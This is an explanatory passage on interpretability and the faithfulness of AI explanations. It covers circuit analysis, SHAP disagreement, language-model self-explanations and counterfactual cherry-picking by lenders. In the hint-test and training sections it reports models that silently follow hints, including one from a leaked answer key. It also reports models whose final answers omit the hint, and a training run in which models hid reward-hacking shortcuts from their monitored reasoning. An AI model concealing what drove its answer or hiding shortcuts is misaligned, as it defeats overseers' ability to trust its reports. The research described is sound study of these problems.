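where D measures the size of a mistake and E means the average over all the chosen questions. A typical question is what the network would output if a certain neuron had a different activation. Researchers would report this error and how uncertain it is. If several explanations tied for the lowest error, they would report them all instead of picking one.

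They would also run the same method on randomised copies of the network. If the method scores at least as well on k out of B copies as it does on the real network, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

One experiment applied this test to BERT, a language model. It used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, to detect whether film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT. However, they did not do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies, so their success was poor evidence that BERT had *learned* to represent sentiment. The test doesn't reject everything, since probes for parts of speech did better on BERT's middle layers than on the randomised copies.

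### Why a good fit can be weak evidence

Comparison with random networks can show that an explanation fits better than chance, but not that it fits better than other explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny model. The model copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1.

If we remove B by setting it to 0, A alone still produces the right output, and B alone does too if we remove A. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} therefore all fit perfectly. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation, so a perfect score for {A} doesn't favour it over {B}, which would score just as well. If all the explanations predict the same result, observing it repeatedly doesn't change their relative odds.

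Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, which are symmetric. Interventions can rule out both. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit {B} omits A and so wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}.

If at least one candidate is exactly right, further questions can only reduce the number of candidates that fit perfectly. Large networks are difficult because they may have many backup pathways, some of which work only in certain situations, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will tell them apart.

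### Different models that make the same prediction

Explanations can also differ because they describe different models. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five types of model on 24 data sets from fields including medicine, finance and criminal justice. Four combine many decision trees. The fifth, logistic regression, is a linear model, which adds up a weighted score for each feature.

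Thackshanaramana compared how each pair of five models ranked the features by SHAP value, using only the test cases for which all five made the same prediction (68.3% of cases on average). In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models, but only 0.42 between a tree-based model and the linear one. For some defendants, a tree-based model and logistic regression both predicted high risk, but the tree-based model gave most weight to prior convictions and logistic regression gave most weight to age.

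There is a mathematical reason to expect such differences. In a linear model, the Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − average of xⱼ),

where wⱼ is the feature's weight. It doesn't depend on the person's other features. In a tree-based model it can, because the effect of income might depend on debt.

The type of model may matter less than these figures suggest. In the experiment Thackshanaramana considers central, two models built with XGBoost, a tree-based method, always agreed perfectly when they differed only in their random seed, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37. But XGBoost's default settings involve almost no randomness, so the experiment may have produced the same model twice. In another comparison, pairs of neural networks agreed only slightly more (0.55) than pairs of different types (0.51 to 0.53).

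The explanation method matters too. The gap between the two averages was 0.26 with SHAP, but only 0.08 when Thackshanaramana used LIME on five of the data sets. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much the explanations of networks that classify chest X-rays changed during further training. Which network had the most stable explanations also depended on which of two attribution methods they used.

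Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, studied models of a single type. One experiment used the Adult Income data set to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Bensmail split the data into training and test sets in five ways and trained 200 neural networks on each training set, varying only random factors such as the initial weights. For each network, Bensmail averaged the SHAP values over people near the borderline between the two predictions, then looked for clusters of networks with similar averages.

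In all five divisions of the data, the networks formed two sizeable clusters, though they were right about 85% of the time. For one person, a network from each cluster gave a probability of 0.500. Capital gains counted strongly against a high-income prediction in one of these networks and only weakly in the other. Averaging across the clusters would produce what Bensmail calls a "ghost explanation", which might not be true of any of the networks.

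The same procedure found only one cluster for networks trained on breast cancer data. For logistic regression on those data, the cluster depended on regularisation strength, a setting that limits the size of the weights. With that setting fixed, there was only one cluster.

Bensmail argues that noise in SHAP can't explain the clusters, because a fixed model always has the same SHAP values. That is true of exact values, but estimates can vary, as Alice's two lists showed. Still, the clusters were mostly similar across divisions of the data, which would be unlikely if they came from random noise.

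Neither study shows that one fixed model has several valid explanations. They involve different models that agree about particular cases but would respond differently to some changes. Suppose a second lender rejects everyone with an income below 50, regardless of debt or guarantor. It would reject our applicant too, but "A guarantor would have secured the loan" is true of the first lender's rule and false of the second's. The test for conflict doesn't apply, because the explanations concern different models. If the applicant asks why the first lender rejected them, an explanation of the second lender's rule is unfaithful.

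These findings matter more to people who choose between models or use them to draw conclusions about the world. A lender that chooses between two equally accurate models may also be choosing which reasons its applicants receive. It also can't treat either model's reasons as a discovery about why people repay loans, because the other model fits the data equally well.

### Ranking rival explanations

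Some researchers think that one explanation of a network can be better than another even when both predict the same outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network's internal structure contains a unique ideal explanation of its behaviour. They distinguish *behavioural* faithfulness, which requires only the right outputs, from *explanatory* faithfulness, which requires an explanation's intermediate values to match the network's activations layer by layer. Ana's and Ben's accounts of the loan program are equally faithful behaviourally, but at most one describes the steps the program follows.

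In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask how to choose between rivals. They begin with a case in which two research teams seemed to have valid explanations of the same model but described inconsistent mechanisms. Their answer is to look for *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. For explanations that already describe a causal mechanism and make testable predictions, they consider three virtues especially important:

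- Simplicity.
- Fruitfulness, or success in predicting data that nobody had when they developed the explanation.
- Being hard to vary, which means that no small modification would give a better balance of accuracy and complexity. In symbols, the explanation is at a local maximum of log(accuracy) − complexity.

They also value unification, the ability to explain several observations together, and complain that most work on circuits neglects it. An account of one circuit would be more convincing if the same components also explained how the network did other tasks.

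The virtues give researchers reasons to prefer one explanation over another, but they may not settle which is best. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that simplicity can be measured by the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description or the length of the shortest program that could generate it, and that these measures can rank explanations differently. In the tiny model, {A} and {B} tie on all three measures. An explanation that ranks lower can still be true.

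Explanatory faithfulness is a better guide, but to apply it, researchers must decide which activations correspond to which steps of an explanation. The alignment tests that Méloux and colleagues used already compared internal steps in this way, and several algorithms and locations still scored perfectly. Even if Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right that a network has only one ideal explanation, researchers still need evidence that distinguishes it from the others, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out in reply to this kind of view.

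### Evidence that could decide

The most useful experiment is one where the rival explanations predict different results. To settle their disagreement about the loan program, Ana and Ben could submit an application with a guarantor and record whether the program reads the income. To test the two interpretations of the XOR circuit, a researcher could force P and Q off together. If two explanations imply the same outputs and internal states under every possible intervention, they don't conflict, and no experiment can distinguish them.

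New inputs can help researchers choose between rival explanations that agree only on the data already tried. For example, photographs of horses without the copyright tag would have shown that the image-recognition system relied on the tag. New inputs can't help when the explanations agree on every possible input, as Ana's and Ben's do.

*Compact proofs* can also provide evidence. Researchers use an explanation of a network to prove that the network's accuracy can't fall below a certain level. They could prove this without an explanation by running the network on every possible input, but that takes a lot of computation. An explanation that captures the real mechanism should allow a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider this a promising way to compare explanations from any method because it tests the explanations' accuracy and simplicity together.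 Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models.

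## When a language model writes several explanations, is each one valid?

People who want to know why a language model gave an answer usually ask it, and it writes a few sentences of reasons. If they ask again, it may write different ones. Researchers call these texts *self-explanations*. They are easy to get and often convincing, but each is another output of the model and may not describe how the model produced its answer.

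### Why the explanations differ

A language model writes in small pieces called *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token then becomes part of the input for the next step.

Suppose a lender replaces its loan rule with a language model, which reads our applicant's file and rejects the application. The applicant asks why, and the reply begins "We rejected you because you had". The next token might be "no" (with a probability of 0.5), "a" (0.3) or "too" (0.2), which could lead to "no guarantor", "a low income" or "too much debt". The applicant could ask three times and get three different explanations for the same rejection.

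The wording of the request can also affect the explanation. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) is about models that judge whether two database records describe the same thing. It reports that when the prompt changed, the models' counterfactual explanations of the same prediction often disagreed. That doesn't show that any of them was false, since several different changes to an input can reverse a prediction.

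An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer, and the model can write any number of them for the same output. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, because the model reads its own reasoning as it writes. Two sampled chains of thought come from separate runs, even if both end in a rejection, so each could be faithful to its own run. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that researchers can't interpret a reasoning model from a single chain and should study the whole range of chains that could follow a prompt.

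### Three claims in one explanation

Suppose our applicant is a ski instructor, and the model writes two explanations on request:

- "You had no guarantor, so the loan was too risky."
- "Your work is seasonal, so the loan was too risky."

Each implies that the rejection was right, that a certain fact about the applicant is true, and that this fact led the model to reject the application. Checking the file settles only whether the facts are true, and both are. To find out whether they led to the rejection, the lender could edit the file and run the model 100 times on each version. The results might look like this:

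| Version of the file | Rejections in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 98 |
| Guarantor added | 4 |
| Seasonal work changed to a permanent job | 97 |
| Income raised to 60 | 96 |
| Income raised to 60 and debt cut to 10 | 5 |

The rejection depended on the missing guarantor but not on the seasonal work. The ski-instructor explanation is therefore unfaithful, even if seasonal workers do default more often. The last two rows show that "your income was too low and your debt too high" would also be valid. A test that changed only one feature at a time would have missed this.

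One of these claims can also be true while another is false. If the applicant would have repaid the loan, the rejection was a mistake, but the guarantor explanation is still faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about wrong predictions in general. If the model had misread the debt as 300, "your debt was 300" would be false about the applicant but might correctly identify what led to the rejection.

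Herrewijnen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that self-explanations are faithful. A model writes an explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to how it computed the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Models also tend to agree with their users, which makes their explanations more convincing without making them more accurate.

### Changing what the explanation cites

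In some experiments the model itself proposes an edit to the text that should change its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) counts such an explanation as faithful if the edited text changes the model's answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a broader test, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, questions from seven data sets, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. That question came from a real record that differed in at most two features.

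The measure, called normalized simulatability gain, is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% with them, the gain would be 30%, the share of errors removed (0.09 / 0.30). Across the 18 models, the actual gain ranged from 11% to 37%. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations improved the predictions of both human participants and language models.

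But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. The model let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve into the men. The principle would have ruled out swerving, so it can't fully explain the first choice.

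Random variation in the models' answers accounts for some of the failed predictions. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly and calculated the highest gain any predictor could have achieved. This maximum was 78% for one model and 91% for the other, but the measured gain was about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from faithfulness. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, predictors still got about nine-tenths of the benefit. For GPT-5 models, for example, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. That seems reasonable, but most of the benefit evidently came from sensible accounts of the task that another model could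 also write.

Herrewijnen and colleagues object to tests that edit the input. Removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the cited factor mattered. A model may also keep predicting a sentiment after researchers delete every word that expressed one, which means those words weren't necessary for the prediction, even if the explanation cited them. The lender's table addresses part of the objection because it covers many runs and includes an edit, the permanent job, that made almost no difference.

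### Adding a hint

Researchers can also add something to the query that may sway the model, then check whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints towards the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

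| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question list this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

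Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model used was only weakly related to its rate.

The two runs differ only in the hint, so by Lipton's Difference Condition the hint explains why the model chose the hinted answer *rather than* its original one. Reasoning that cites only facts about the subject doesn't explain the change, because the same facts were available without the hint. That reasoning might still describe part of what led to the answer, so failing to mention the hint shows that it left out something important, but not that everything in it was false.

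Some switches may have happened by chance, because Young ran each version only once. The sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, led to 186 switches in the same number of runs. Chance therefore probably explains few of the 3,232 switches in the last row, but it could explain a larger share of the 650 in the first.

The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for key phrases gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the reasoning that contained no key phrase raised it to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the lowest rate because it judged whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint, and a model might mention the professor's opinion but present its answer as the result of its own calculation.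 Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the panel method (98.9%) but seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%).

These differences make it risky to compare rates across experiments. Young reports that Chen and colleagues, who devised the six types of hint, found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge's standard was broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

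The final answer that users see may be less complete than the model's reasoning. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of their final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers may also omit it because they are summaries. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer won't learn that the reasoning mentioned the hint.

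Another problem with hint tests, according to Mayne and colleagues, is that hints mislead models less often as the models get better, which leaves fewer cases to study. Their own test doesn't depend on misleading the model.

### When training changes the written reasoning

Training can make a model less likely to mention something without making it less likely to do it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training process could see the model's written reasoning and put pressure on it. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. (A shortcut here is a way to score well without doing the task as intended.)

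Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the frequency of these words stayed about the same. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less often.

Anyone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have seen fewer and fewer mentions of shortcuts, and might have concluded that the training was working. Reading more samples would not have corrected this mistake, because the same training had shaped all of them.

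### Comparing the text with internal evidence

Researchers can also compare an explanation with measurements of the model. Young describes a method that makes a model unlearn a step of its reasoning to see whether its prediction changes. Mayne and colleagues describe another that compares the parts of the input that matter most to the answer with those that matter most to the explanation. This method assumes that the two sets of parts will match if the explanation is faithful, but a true explanation that cites only the missing guarantor might fail the test.

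The measurements themselves depend on what researchers want to explain. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) applies one method, Integrated Gradients, to the same model, prompt and generated text, and gets different attributions for different questions. Attribution is difficult here because each token a model writes is both an output and an input to later steps.

Suppose a model miscalculates 7 × 8 as 54 and then writes, "So the total is 54." The first "54" may correctly explain why the model wrote the second. But it can't explain to the user where the mistake came from, because it is the mistake. To explain that, the attribution has to go back to the prompt and the model's calculation.

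### Why this word rather than that one?

Contrastive methods make the question more definite by specifying a foil. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) presents one such method for models that assign labels to text. In one task, the model identifies a person's occupation from a short biography. If it chooses "dentist", a user might ask why it chose dentist rather than accountant, or rather than surgeon.

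The last layer of such a model turns its representation of the text, a list of numbers **h**, into a score for each label by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. To compare two labels, we can subtract their weights:

**u** = **w**(fact) − **w**(foil).

The model scores the fact higher than the foil exactly when **u** · **h** is above zero. Anything in **h** that supports both labels equally cancels out.

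A simple model could represent a biography with three numbers, for medical, dental and financial content. Suppose one biography has the values (1, 1, 0), and the weights are (2, 2, 0) for dentist, (2, −1, 0) for surgeon and (−1, 0, 2) for accountant. The scores are 4, 1 and −1, so the model predicts dentist.

| Contrast | From medical content | From dental content | From financial content | Total difference |
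|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist rather than surgeon | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dentist rather than accountant | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Medical content helps explain why the model didn't choose accountant, but not why it didn't choose surgeon. Real representations have many more numbers, and few of them have such clear meanings. Jacovi and colleagues therefore kept only the part of **h** that lies along **u**, which they calculated as

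(**uu**ᵀ / **u**ᵀ**u**) **h**.

They then removed a word or concept and measured how much the fact's share of the combined probability of the fact and the foil fell. If the model gave "dentist" (the fact) a probability of 0.6 and "surgeon" (the foil) 0.2, the share for "dentist" would be 0.75. If removing the word "oral" made both probabilities 0.4, that share would fall to 0.5, so the effect of "oral" on this contrast would be 0.25.

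In one experiment, the model RoBERTa predicted whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models often predict that a sentence follows if all its main words appear in the other sentence. Jacovi and colleagues found that this overlap had an effect of 0.433 on the choice of "follows" rather than "neither", but only 0.006 on the choice of "follows" rather than "contradicts". Citing the overlap would therefore be a good answer to why the model didn't choose "neither", but almost useless for explaining why it didn't choose "contradicts".

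*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies the same idea to mistakes by modern language models. These models choose among a whole vocabulary of tokens, so the fact is a wrong token and the foil is a plausible alternative. The method starts from the difference between their raw scores, or *logits*:

Δ = logit(wrong token) − logit(alternative token).

It then passes this difference back through the network's layers to the input, at each step dividing it among the values that contributed. The variant it uses doesn't require the shares to add up exactly at every layer, but gives more faithful attributions than the alternatives.

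Suppose a model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The word "Australia" in the prompt supports both Sydney and Canberra, so its influence would largely cancel out when the two answers are compared. If the prompt also mentioned the country's largest city, that phrase might get a large share of the credit for the model choosing Sydney over Canberra. A researcher could then delete the phrase and see whether the model's answer changed to Canberra.

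A contrastive attribution can therefore help check a self-explanation, provided both address the same contrast. "Because the question was about Australia" may faithfully explain why the model wrote Sydney rather than Paris, but it would do badly in a test that used Canberra as the foil.

### What agreement and variety are evidence of

Suppose the lender asks its model 100 times why it rejected the applicant, and 90 of the replies cite the missing guarantor. This shows that the model tends to cite a missing guarantor. It is evidence that the missing guarantor led to the rejection only if the model would cite it less often when it had made no difference.

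The lender could find out by editing other files to see which rejections depended on a guarantor, then asking the model to explain all the rejections. If 90% of its replies cited the guarantor when it mattered and 85% did when it didn't, a reply citing the guarantor would multiply the odds that it mattered by only 90/85, or about 1.06. If the figures were 90% and 10%, it would multiply the odds by 9. Further replies about the same rejection would add much less evidence, because they come from the same model and probably share the same errors.

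Explanations can even agree completely and still mislead. By Young's keyword count, none of GPT-OSS-120B's final answers mentioned the hint in the cases where it changed the model's answer, although the model's reasoning mentioned it in 93% of those cases.

Explanations can differ and still all be valid. The lender's edits confirmed both the guarantor explanation and the income-and-debt explanation, and ruled out the one about seasonal work. Sampled explanations can be a useful list of possibilities to test, but how often each one appears doesn't show which are valid.

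Some variety in explanations reflects people's reasons rather than the model's. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that people may label the same message as hate speech for different reasons, because they have different backgrounds and values. They therefore recommend comparing a model's explanation with several human ones when judging its plausibility. The human explanations can all be good justifications for the label, but a good justification doesn't have to describe why the model chose it.

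Variety among explanations is more informative when researchers can connect it to differences in what the model does. *Thought Branches* kept a chain of thought up to a certain point, regenerated the rest many times and compared the results. If the final decisions change a lot when a sentence is missing, that sentence probably mattered. Sentences about self-preservation had only a small effect on the models' decisions, so even a reason that a model writes down before it decides may have done little to produce the decision.

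## How should an explainer choose among valid explanations, and how can the choice mislead?

The lender tested its language model's reasons by editing the applicant's file and found two valid explanations for the rejection. Both would fit in a rejection letter, but a larger model could have far too many to send, so someone would have to choose among them. If the lender chooses, its own interests could influence which explanations the applicant sees.

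### A procedure for choosing

One reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Find out what the person is comparing the outcome with, and what they want the answer for. Two people can ask "Why?" about the same output and need different answers.
2. Generate candidates with more than one kind of method. A search for counterfactual changes won't return feature attributions, so relying on one method rules out some answers before anyone has considered the question.
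3. Discard the candidates that aren't faithful. This has to come before any judgement of usefulness, because false explanations can be appealing. "Stop changing jobs" is easy advice to follow.
4. Keep the candidates that answer the contrast in the question.
5. Select from these by what the person doesn't already know and can use. The human preference for abnormal causes can break ties here, but no earlier, because what is abnormal depends on the other applicants as well as the model.
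6. Say that other explanations exist and how to get them. Otherwise, people may take "You had no guarantor" to mean that nothing else would have helped, which is false.

Steps 3 and 4 apply the two tests of validity. The explainer has discretion only from step 5 on, and most of the opportunities for abuse arise there too.

Our applicant, an auditor and a developer could all ask about the same rejection under the loan rule.

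| Who asks | What they want to know | A useful true answer |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | What would have got me the loan? | A guarantor |
| An auditor | Could anything improper in the file have affected this decision? | No. An income of 40 and no guarantor guaranteed a rejection, whatever else was in the file |
| A developer | Why does the log show that the program never read the debt? | It found no guarantor and then an income below 50, so it stopped |

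The answer for the applicant assumes that they know someone who would act as guarantor. If they don't, the lender should start with the income and debt limits instead, although the rejection is the same. The answer for the auditor is a sufficient reason, so it shows that the applicant's name, for example, made no difference. The answer for the developer describes one run of one program, not the rule.

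### When nobody states a foil

*Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (Iser, 2024) observes that people usually leave the foil unstated because the context supplies it. A loan decision has only two outcomes, so the foil is nearly always approval. It is harder to tell which case the applicant is comparing theirs with. It might be a neighbour's application, their own from last year, or what an adviser led them to expect.

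If the explainer can easily ask which comparison the person has in mind, as a chatbot can, it should ask. The writer of a letter has to guess, and can use clues such as an earlier approval on file. The letter should then state the comparison it assumes: "Compared with your successful application last year, your income is lower and your debt is higher." An applicant who wanted a comparison with the neighbour can see that this answers a different question, and ask again.

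The number of explanations to show depends on how confident the explainer is about which question the reader is asking. An extra explanation is worth including if its likely benefit outweighs the effort of reading it and the risk of misreading it. If nine out of ten applicants want to know how to get a loan, one explanation and an offer of others is usually enough. If half want that and half want a comparison with last year, the letter should give both answers and label each with its question. Labels matter because the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed used unlabelled explanations to answer questions that those explanations couldn't answer.

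The choice also depends on the stakes. Picking the wrong explanation for a film recommendation does little harm to someone who is just curious, but a person who wants to challenge a refusal may need several explanations, especially if the explainer would prefer the refusal to stand.

### Letting software choose

Iser proposes treating selection as a *MaxSAT* problem, in which a program receives a list of logical conditions and tries to satisfy as many as possible. Some conditions can be compulsory, and others can be weighted by importance.

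For the loan rule, let g, i and d be true if the explanation tells the applicant to change the guarantor, the income and the debt respectively. The compulsory part is

(g ∨ i) ∧ (g ∨ d).

A successful change has to break both sufficient reasons for the rejection, so each bracket corresponds to one of them. The optional conditions are "not g", "not i" and "not d", each weighted by how hard that change would be. If the weights are equal, the program selects the guarantor, which breaks only one optional condition. If finding a guarantor has a weight of 5 and the other changes have weights of 2, it selects the changes to income and debt, for a total penalty of 4. Somebody has to set these weights, and the program finds the best answer for the ones it receives.

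Iser's criteria also include *generality* (covering as many cases in the data as possible) and *anomaly* (covering as few as possible). These two conflict, so a program that uses both needs a way to balance them. Even "smallest" can mean either that no change can be dropped from the set or that no other set has fewer changes. The set {income, debt} meets only the first definition, because {guarantor} has fewer members.

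This approach's main advantage is that it works from an exact logical description of the model, so the candidate explanations are certain to be faithful to that description. The calculations can be slow for large models. Iser's position paper doesn't test whether people find the selected explanations helpful.

Most programs that look for counterfactuals use a numerical search instead. In the standard version that Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, describe, the program looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

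loss(M(x′), M(x)) + λ · cost(x, x′).

Here M is the model and x is the original input. The loss term pushes the search towards inputs that get a different result, the cost term keeps x′ close to x, and λ sets the balance between them.

This produces one counterfactual. DiCE, a method that Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan published in 2020, looks for a set of k different ones, c₁ to cₖ, by minimising

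(1/k) Σ loss(cᵢ) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K).

K is a table of how similar each pair of counterfactuals is, with entries 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). Its determinant, det(K), is 0 if any two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 1 as they all move apart. A higher λ₁ gives more weight to closeness to the original input, and a higher λ₂ to variety.

Suppose that adding a guarantor, raising income by 10 and cutting debt by 10 each count as a distance of 1. The program could return either of these pairs, all of which win approval and so have a loss of zero:

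| Pair of counterfactuals | Average distance from the application | det(K) |
|---|---|---|
| Add a guarantor; add a guarantor and raise income to 41 | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| Add a guarantor; raise income to 50 and cut debt to 20 | 1.50 | 0.94 |

The first pair is closer to the application, but its second option is pointless. If λ₁ is 1, the program chooses the second pair when λ₂ is above about 0.59. A varied set is more likely to include something the applicant can do. But the formula rewards distance between options, not relevance, so it can still omit the factor that matters most to the applicant.

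Counterfactuals can also go out of date. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a lender rejects an applicant who earns £50,000, and the explanation is that £55,000 would have been enough. By the time the applicant earns that much, the lender may have retrained its model and may reject them again. If it does, the explanation is still true of the first decision, but following it didn't get the applicant the loan. Some methods guard against this by looking for changes that clear the model's threshold by a margin, which can require a bigger change from the applicant.

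### How a true explanation can hide something

Suppose the lender quietly adds a third way to get a loan. Applicants born in the country now also qualify with an income of at least 40 and a debt of at most 30. Our applicant was born abroad, so the rule still rejects them, and the lender writes, "You had no guarantor."

That explanation is faithful, and it explains why the rule rejected the applicant rather than approving them. But an applicant born in the country, with the same income and debt and no guarantor, would have got the loan. Three minimal changes would now each have secured approval: {guarantor}, {income, debt} and {place of birth}. The lender has mentioned the most innocent one.

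The lender could even defend leaving out place of birth as considerate, since nobody can change where they were born. Step 5 of the procedure would leave it out for the same reason if the applicant only wanted advice. But place of birth is the most useful fact for an applicant who wants to challenge the decision, so the explainer has to establish the purpose of the explanation first.

A better question can expose the hidden factor. If the applicant asks, "Why did you reject me but approve my colleague, who earns and owes the same and has no guarantor either?", the only true answer is place of birth. But the applicant can ask this only if they know of such a colleague.

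An auditor could instead ask for a sufficient reason. Changing the place of birth alone would reverse the decision, so every sufficient reason must include it. The two sufficient reasons here both contain the missing guarantor and the foreign birthplace, and one adds the income while the other adds the debt. The lender could not give a complete sufficient reason without revealing that birthplace was a factor. This safeguard is weaker for a factor that matters only in combination with another, as income and debt do here, because some sufficient reasons leave it out.

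### What counts as cherry-picking?

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* gives a formal definition. A provider's procedure consists of a set of models, a set of explanation methods and a *utility function*, which scores each explanation of an input. The candidates are all the explanations that the models and methods can produce. The provider ranks them by score, with a fixed rule for ties. An explanation e of an input x is cherry-picked if

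rankₓ(e) > 1,

which means that the procedure ranked another explanation higher.

In one of the paper's examples, a lender says it prefers explanations that change as few features as possible. It tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been male, with nothing else changed. That explanation changes only one feature, so the lender did not follow its stated preference.

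The definition doesn't cover every misleading choice. "You had no guarantor" and "You were born abroad" each cite one feature, so they tie under the same preference, and whether the first is cherry-picked depends on the rule for breaking ties. If the lender's stated rule is to prefer changes that people can make, place of birth will never come first. The lender could then hide this factor from every applicant without cherry-picking. The paper deliberately does not address whether the provider's rule is fair.

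A provider can also look at the candidates first and choose a rule afterwards. The paper calls this *omittance* and illustrates it with a 30-year-old woman who has an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. Two of the counterfactuals that would get her a loan are:

- being male and earning €3,000 more;
- earning €1,000 more, having a permanent job and being a year older.

The first changes fewer features, but if the lender rescales the features and measures the overall distance, the second is slightly closer (1.025 versus 1.044). Both measures are common and easy to defend, so a lender that wanted to avoid mentioning gender could say that it uses distance.

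### What can an auditor detect?

Whether an auditor can catch a provider depends on what the provider discloses.

| Level of access | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The stated models, methods, random seeds and utility function | Whether the reported explanation comes first when the auditor reruns the procedure |
| Partial | Some of these, such as the code without the random seeds | Whether the explanation looks like a typical result |
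| Explanations only | The explanations that people received | Very little, unless the auditor knows what kind of model produced them |

Even full access covers only the procedure that the provider states, so outsiders can't rule out that the provider tried other procedures without disclosing them.

The paper's experiments use the Adult data set and a random forest. In the first set-up, DiCE runs with ten random seeds to produce ten candidate explanations for each person. The provider secretly avoids any that change sex, relationship or marital status. If the provider claims to choose the closest counterfactual, an auditor who reruns the procedure for ten people finds explanations that aren't the closest. If the provider claims to choose the one with the fewest changes, the auditor finds nothing wrong in the first ten cases and has to check 100 people to find eight whose explanation changes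 more features than necessary.

An auditor with full access can solve much of this problem by checking more cases, as long as the rule was fixed in advance. If 8% of all cases reveal a discrepancy, checking ten at random gives the auditor a 57% chance of finding at least one, and checking 50 raises that chance to about 98%. A larger sample doesn't help if the provider chose the rule to fit the explanations.

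The second experiment, on partial access, compares runs in which DiCE could change any feature with runs in which it could change only non-sensitive ones. There were 100 pairs of runs, with different random seeds for the model or the search, and each run explained the same 500 cases. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so the explanations that avoided sensitive features looked better by that measure.

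This can happen because the version of DiCE in the experiment stops at the first counterfactual it finds, which may not be the best one. It searches by swapping in values from other people's records, first one feature at a time and then more. Ruling out some features can, by luck, lead this search to a shorter answer. An auditor who doesn't know the seeds therefore can't tell much from the average quality of the explanations.

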